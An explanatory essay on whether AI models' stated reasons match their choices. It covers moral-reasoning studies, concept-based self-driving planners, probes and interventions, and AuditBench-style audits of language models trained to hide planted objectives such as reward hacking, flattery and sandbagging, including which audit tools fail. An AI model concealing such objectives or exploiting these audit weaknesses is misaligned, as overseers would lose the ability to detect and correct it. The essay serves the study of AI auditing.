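If a model's stated reasons determine its choices, the reasons and choices should at least be consistent. Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Another language model sorted the models' explanations by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. It placed 86% of the explanations in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people.

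Explanations and choices were fairly closely related overall, with a Cramér's V of 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. But some models combined high-minded explanations with choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. The researchers call this mismatch "moral decoupling", and suggest that training has taught the models to sound morally mature without reasoning that way.

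The evidence for decoupling is weak because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons rather than choices. A person at almost any stage could argue for or against stealing the drug, so it is unclear how a choice alone can belong to stage 3. Kasat and colleagues also treat it as a bad sign that each model stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas. But someone who always reasoned from principles would do the same, and could still reach different conclusions when the facts differed. The researchers describe their explanation as a hypothesis that behaviour alone cannot prove.

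A perfect match between a model's explanations and its choices would not help solve the facsimile problem, because a model that picked an option first and then wrote the argument that usually goes with it would also match perfectly.

### Whether the choices form a ranking

Researchers can also ignore a model's explanations and examine whether its choices could have come from weighing values. Suppose a model judges that hurting someone's feelings is worse than disloyalty, that disloyalty is worse than damaging a temple, and that damaging a temple is worse than hurting someone's feelings. No set of weights could produce these three judgements. Choices that avoid such circles are called transitive.

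Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for circular rankings in five models. They used short descriptions of acts that each violated one of seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical wellbeing. For each of the 21 possible pairs of principles, the models chose which violation was worse. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and with the descriptions in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to each answer, so they did not need to ask each question repeatedly.

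In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers formed a single ranking. Only 8 sets did so when the researchers required a probability of at least 90% for every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. The researchers also considered that a model might draw on several rankings, as a group of people with different values would. If such a model always judged *x* worse than *y* and *y* worse than *z*, it would also have to judge *x* worse than *z* every time, because all its rankings would agree on that. Only 13 sets met the conditions of this kind.

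Wasson and colleagues describe the structure they found as partial and unstable. Still, 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. A model can answer 21 two-way questions in 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways, and only 7! = 5,040 of them correspond to a ranking of seven principles. A model answering at random would therefore pass about once in 400 attempts.

A model could also produce a perfect ranking without weighing values or relying on chance. If the seven violations always appeared in the same relative order, it could choose whichever came first, and reversing the order would then reverse its ranking. Something like this may have happened in part. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the circular choices that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, Grok's ranking almost completely reversed.

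When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have clear and very similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those models, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. A developer who looked only at the averages could credit a model with values it had not applied consistently in any one set.

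The study tested the models only when answering immediately, and their choices might be more consistent if they reasoned first. People's moral judgements also depend somewhat on the order of the options. But a model's explanation for a choice is hard to accept if swapping two sentences reverses the choice.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested whether rewording a situation changes what a model decides. They gave nine models three simulated jobs, each ending in a decision that reasonable people could make either way. In one, a model monitoring a chemical plant had to decide whether to stop a leak or wait for the legal review that its instructions required. The researchers wrote five versions of each situation with the same morally relevant facts, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of seriousness. In the most extreme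 case, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one job.

Suppose a model explains that it waited because the legal review was unfinished. If it acts in a reworded version where the review is equally unfinished, the review cannot be the whole reason. A defender could reply that the model was nearly indifferent between waiting and acting, so a trivial difference changed its decision. In the braking example, a driver with a weight of 201 barely prefers to brake at a 1% risk, and a slight change in how the scene looks could reverse the decision. Near-indifference could account for some of the shifts, but if it accounts for all of them, the models were nearly indifferent surprisingly often.

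The results also varied greatly between jobs. On the researchers' measure of coherence, which runs from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on a job answering questions about a financial company's privacy policy. A developer who sees good explanations and steady choices in one setting can therefore infer little about another.

Consistency can also be a fault. In the privacy job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently gave customers specific details, even in a version where the legal team had found errors in the internal documents and the customer preferred to read the policy online. If it had said it was respecting the customer's interests, that explanation would have sounded good and fitted most of its choices, even though the customer's wishes had too little effect on what it did.

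### Strong and weak alignment

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think no amount of good output is enough without understanding. In 2024, Mehdi Khamassi and colleagues distinguished strong from weak alignment with human values. A weakly aligned system gives statistically satisfactory answers in many common situations, while a strongly aligned one can also understand and reason about what people intend and what their actions will cause. Khamassi and colleagues argued that a system needs these abilities to recognise when a situation puts a human value at risk, and gave examples in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot failed to do so. They compared language models to the person in John Searle's "Chinese room", who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding a word.

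One reply is that this argument combines two claims, and the first could be false even if the second is true. The first is that systems without such understanding will miss unfamiliar threats. Researchers can test this prediction with new cases like those that Kilov and colleagues wrote. If a system recognised nearly every threat in a wide range of new cases, the failures of chatbots from 2024 would be poor evidence against it. The second claim is that such a system would still lack something important because nothing in it understands what harm is. That may be true, but it would not make a pedestrian less safe.

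Khamassi and colleagues can answer that nobody can test every unfamiliar case, so a reason to expect success in untested ones would be valuable. This is right, and faithful explanations would be worth having because they could provide such a reason. If a car really slows because a hidden child might run out, engineers can expect it to slow at hedges and ice cream vans that never appeared in a test.

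### From the explanation to the brake

The sentence about the child shows at least that the model has learned to connect parked vans with children running out. If the sentence appears when engineers add a football to the scene and disappears when they remove it, the model is also using what the cameras recorded. Neither result shows that the possibility of a child affects braking. To show that, engineers would have to find that the path changes along with the sentence in paired scenes, and that it changes more than when they add something irrelevant, such as a plastic bag.

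Engineers could also keep the scene the same and replace the model's explanation before it plans its path. In an invented example, a model slows in 90 of 100 scenes when it uses its own explanations. If it still slows in 89 after engineers replace each explanation with "the road is clear, so maintain speed", the words have almost no effect on the path. If it slows in only 30, they have a large effect. A large effect would also have a drawback, since a false sentence should not stop a car from slowing for a child.

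A result of 89 would not prove the original explanation false, either. A passenger who says "you slowed because of that football" may be right, although the remark had no effect on the driver. Similarly, the network might estimate how likely a child is to appear, and that one estimate might produce both the sentence and the braking. The explanation would then be accurate even though the path never depended on the words. To test this, engineers would have to change the estimate directly and see whether the car still slows down.

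## Evidence from inside the model

Engineers with access to a driving network can get one kind of evidence by looking for an estimate such as "vulnerable person near the road" and another kind by changing that estimate.

The engineers can look for the estimate with a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the network's internal activity. For each video frame, that activity is a long list of numbers. The engineers label which frames show a vulnerable person near the road, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart, usually by finding a weighted sum of the numbers that is high for one group and low for the other. If the probe classifies about 97% of new frames correctly, the network contains the information. In an intervention, the engineers change the activity. They might lower the weighted sum, let the rest of the network run, and see whether the planned path still includes braking.

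Suppose that only two of the numbers matter. One, *p*, is 1 when a vulnerable person is near the road and 0 otherwise. The other, *u*, is 1 when there is an upright shape on a marked crossing. The harm-avoiding car brakes when *p* is 1. A second car also computes *p* but brakes when *u* is 1. A probe can read *p* perfectly in both cars. The engineers then take a scene with a pedestrian on a marked crossing, set *p* to 0 and leave *u* at 1. The harm-avoiding car no longer brakes, but the second car still does. Both networks represent the danger to people, but only the intervention shows that the first car uses this information to brake and the second does not.

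In a real network, a large enough disturbance might stop a car braking whatever the disturbed numbers represent, so engineers need to compare the targeted edit with random edits of the same size. If a car normally brakes in 95 of 100 scenes, but in only 20 after the targeted edit and 93 after the random ones, its braking probably depends on the estimate. Engineers can also raise *p* on an empty road and see whether the car brakes. In the persona experiments on language models, researchers intervened too, suppressing a villain-like pattern and preventing broad misalignment.

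### A planner that decides through named concepts

Engineers can also build a network so that its decisions must pass through concepts they have named. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) did this with CW-Net ("concept-wrapper network") in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. The researchers, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, started with a planner that had learned from 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning. The planner generates several possible paths, gives each a reward for how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the one with the highest reward.

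CW-Net keeps most of this network unchanged but replaces the final layer with two new ones. One scores each path for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the other calculates the reward from those scores alone. The researchers trained the new layers to match labels for the type of scene and to choose the same paths as the original planner. In simulation, CW-Net's driving scores were within 1% of the original planner's on every measure, but it was much less reliable at naming concepts. Its average precision on held-out data was 23%, so most of the concepts it flagged did not match the labels.

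The researchers then put CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver, on a closed course and a private lot. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) also mentions public roads around Las Vegas. Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the researchers, describes the planner as an early experimental version with notable gaps.

The car repeatedly stopped just before a pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver assumed the zone was the reason. But the display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car farther from some parked vehicles, that probability fell and the car set off again. The researchers used a variant of CW-Net here, so this example is weaker evidence about the design described above.

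At another spot, the car stopped beside a traffic cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, with almost the same pattern of speeds and scores, so the cone was not the cause. The test is less conclusive about whether the high score made the car stop, since removing the cone left the rest of the scene in place. Lowering the score directly would have been a better test.

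The tests with a cyclist are the most relevant to values. The car stopped safely every time, but the concept classifier's probability for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. The car's built-in safety rules had overruled the planner and stopped the car. Someone who only watched the car might have credited the planner with protecting cyclists. The low probability did not prove otherwise, because the classifier was unreliable, but it gave people a reason to investigate.

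To test whether such explanations help other people, the researchers showed 120 online participants a reconstruction of these events. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed much less with the driver's mistaken ideas than those who saw generic explanations (average ratings of 3.37 versus 5.46). A persuasive but false explanation could have had the same effect, so this result concerns how useful the explanations are to people, not whether they are faithful.

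*Nature* published a later version of the research under the same title (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026). *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) reports that the explanations again helped safety drivers predict what the car would do, and that a larger simulation study with non-experts gave similar results.

### Whether the named concepts carry the decision

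The researchers call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the reward depends only on the concept scores. Tomov goes further and writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. The cyclist tests are a counterexample, because the safety rules made the car brake.

The argument also has a gap when the planner is in control. As Kenny and colleagues describe it, the reward layer seems to receive raw scores, which a separate step converts into the probabilities on the display. Under one common conversion, a raw score of −5 becomes 0.7% and a score of −7 becomes 0.1%. The driver would see "close to cyclist" at less than 1% in both cases and conclude that it had not affected the decision, yet the reward layer could favour braking at one score and not at the other. The network could therefore use small variations in this score to carry information about something else.

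In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) checked for effects of this kind. They tested CW-Net's design on two simulated tasks, flying one aircraft behind another and driving a car around a track. For each test, they combined the internal values for the concepts from different scenes and ran the mixture through the network's final layers. They measured how much the output changed when they swapped one concept's values. If the explanations are faithful, concepts absent from a scene should have almost no effect on the output.

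CW-Net recognised the two pairs of aircraft concepts with 91% and 98% accuracy, and the driving concepts with 90%. But the concepts that were present accounted for only 50% of the effect on the controls in the aircraft, where two of the four concepts are present at any time, and 33% in the car, where one of three is. These are the shares one would expect if every concept had the same influence whether or not it was present. A display could therefore show the right concept nearly every time and still reveal little about what moved the controls.

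This shows that forcing every decision through named concepts does not guarantee that the displayed concepts are the reason for it. Rountree and colleagues did not test the planner in Motional's car, so their result does not prove that the car's explanations were wrong. Julie Shah, one of the senior researchers on CW-Net, also worked on this study, so the criticism comes partly from the same group.

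Rountree and colleagues also built an alternative, CCW-Net, which pushes the values of absent concepts towards zero. Training also penalises it when an absent concept affects the output. The concepts present accounted for 94.5% of the effect in the aircraft and 89.8% in the car. Most of the gain came from the new architecture, since the figures were 88.1% and 87.5% without the extra penalties. However, CCW-Net copied the expert's actions less accurately on the driving task, with an average squared error of 0.042 compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, although both completed the task.

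The driving concepts in this experiment were "left", "right" and "straight". They describe what the car is doing, not why, so even a perfect result would not show whether it had turned left to avoid someone. To find that out, researchers would have to run the same test with a concept such as "person at risk".

### Searching for a planted objective

Engineers can train a probe only for a concept they have thought of, and auditors often don't know what they are looking for. Researchers therefore practise on language models with planted objectives. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores in ways its developers would not want, which is known as reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

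Four teams and one model are too few to show how much access to internals or training data helps. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another audit game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which access to only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

In AuditBench, a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to disclose the behaviour, which gave 56 models. An automated investigator, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess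 was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. In this tool, another model wrote many openings of texts, and the audited model continued them outside its usual chat format. The continuations often reflected the audited model's training data. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. When a similar tool made that model write messages as a user, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the behaviour.

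Tools that use a model's internal activity had mixed results. One of them, the sparse autoencoder, breaks that activity into many separate features that people or other models can label. In a model opposed to AI regulation, it showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator found the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. In a model that cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, it showed relevant features about programming competitions, but the investigator still asked only generic questions about puzzles and code.

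The internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool of any kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

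One internal tool, which shifted the model's activity in a direction associated with honesty, made audits much worse, reducing the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. An engineer who edits a driving network could be misled in the same way if the edit creates behaviour the original network would never show.

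These results also affect how much a developer should trust an audit that finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that audits never produce false alarms. If audits find such objectives 58% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 10%. If they find them 22% of the time, the chance falls only to about 16%. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more capable investigators might do better, but they also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training, so the real success rate could be lower.

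### What training records can add

If engineers have the training data, they can check whether it ever separated a value from a proxy. Suppose they sort a million recorded scenes by whether someone was at risk and whether there was an upright shape on a marked crossing:

| | Upright shape on a crossing | No such shape |
|---|---|---|
| Someone at risk | 40,000 | 0 |
| Nobody at risk | 0 | 960,000 |

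Because of the two zeros, a network trained on the recordings was never penalised for braking at shapes instead of danger. The zeros do not show which rule the network learned, but the engineers could test this by staging two scenes, one with a person at risk away from a crossing and one with a harmless shape on a crossing. If the top right cell contained 500 scenes in which drivers braked, the engineers could also check whether the network had learned to brake in those.

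Records would have been useful after the cyclist tests. Kenny and colleagues suggest that, besides the missing inputs, the training data may have contained too few cyclists, or an adjustment for uneven data may not have worked. Engineers could check whether there were too few cyclists by counting them. According to Infobae's *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento* (2026), the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. With labels like these, engineers could also count how often a cyclist appears without another vehicle nearby. If that never happened, a network that appeared to brake for cyclists might only be braking for the vehicles beside them.

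The table works only for proxies that someone thinks to list. Even a careful reader of the data may be unable to detect some influences, such as those in the number sequences that passed misalignment from one language model to another.

Internal evidence can partly make up for missing records. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an automated investigator compared a model's activity before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than investigators that only prompted the model. Someone auditing a self-driving car without access to its training data might use the same method to learn what a software update had taught it, though nobody in this work tried the method on a driving network.

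### When a concept and its proxy share a signal

A probe can detect the wrong thing for the same reason a car can learn the wrong rule. In the recordings counted in the table, *p* and *u* are always equal, so a probe trained to detect a vulnerable person does just as well by averaging the two. When engineers lower this average to zero, they lower both numbers, and even the shape-braking car stops braking. The intervention leaves the ambiguity in the data unresolved, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that danger to people governs the car's brake.

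The best answer is to use separating cases when studying the network's internals as well as its behavior. If the engineers train the probe on scenes that include people lying in the road and cardboard figures on crossings, the probe can no longer succeed by averaging *p* and *u* and has to read *p*. Lowering *p* alone then doesn't change the shape-braking car's braking. In some networks, the engineers may find only one signal, which rises for every upright pedestrian but not for the fallen man. They should then describe it as a shape signal, whatever label they used to find it.

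This rules out only the proxies that engineers have thought to test. The signal might still depend on something they kept the same in every staged scene, such as daylight. But intervening is still better than just watching the car brake, because it can show that two identical-looking stops depend on different information.

### Who chooses the labels

The choice of concepts also limits what researchers can find. CW-Net's "close to cyclist" concept describes a type of scene. A car could brake when this concept's score is high because a cyclist might get hurt, or because human drivers in the training data usually slowed down near cyclists. Similarly, Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can indicate that a scene resembles scenes labeled "approaching stopped vehicle", but not why the planner treats it as one.

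Labels can also be wrong. When Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in the aircraft task, CCW-Net still recognised concepts with about 96% accuracy, but the share of the effect carried by the concepts present fell from 97% to 72%. An engineer who checked only the accuracy would have missed this drop. Having fewer labels did much less damage. The share was still 93% when only a tenth of the data had labels.

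Engineers can test whether their labels account for the decision. If the concepts present carry only the share of the effect expected by chance, engineers can tell that something else is influencing the decision, even if they don't know what it is. A high share is less informative. In CCW-Net, all of the effect has to pass through the chosen concepts, so the share can be high even if people chose an unhelpful list. Removing one concept from the aircraft task left the remaining concepts with shares of 80% to 95%, which would still look good to someone who didn't know a concept was missing.

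Sparse autoencoders find features before anyone names them, so they depend less on a prepared list of what to look for. Someone still has to interpret the features, and the investigator in AuditBench sometimes had the right ones but drew no useful conclusion from them.

### Whether a result carries over

Tools that worked on some of AuditBench's models did nothing or caused harm on others, even though every model in the main comparison started from the same Llama model. Moving from a simulated track to a city street, or from a language model to a planner, is a much bigger change than switching between those models. An intervention also shows what controlled the brake only in the scenes where someone tried it. In clear weather, a network might brake based on its estimate of danger, but in fog it might rely on shapes instead.

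Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of them future systems will most resemble. Developers of automated cars could similarly train several planners to brake for shapes, using different methods, and several others to brake for danger, then measure how often their tools tell the two kinds apart. If the tools fail on planners whose rule the developers already know, a reassuring result on a planner whose rule nobody knows is weak evidence that it brakes for danger.

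If the tools work, engineers can repeat the intervention in the conditions where the car will drive, and again after each software update. They would test scenes with the man lying in the lane at night, in rain and on roads without crossings. In each scene, they would check that the danger estimate rises and that the car no longer brakes when they lower the estimate.
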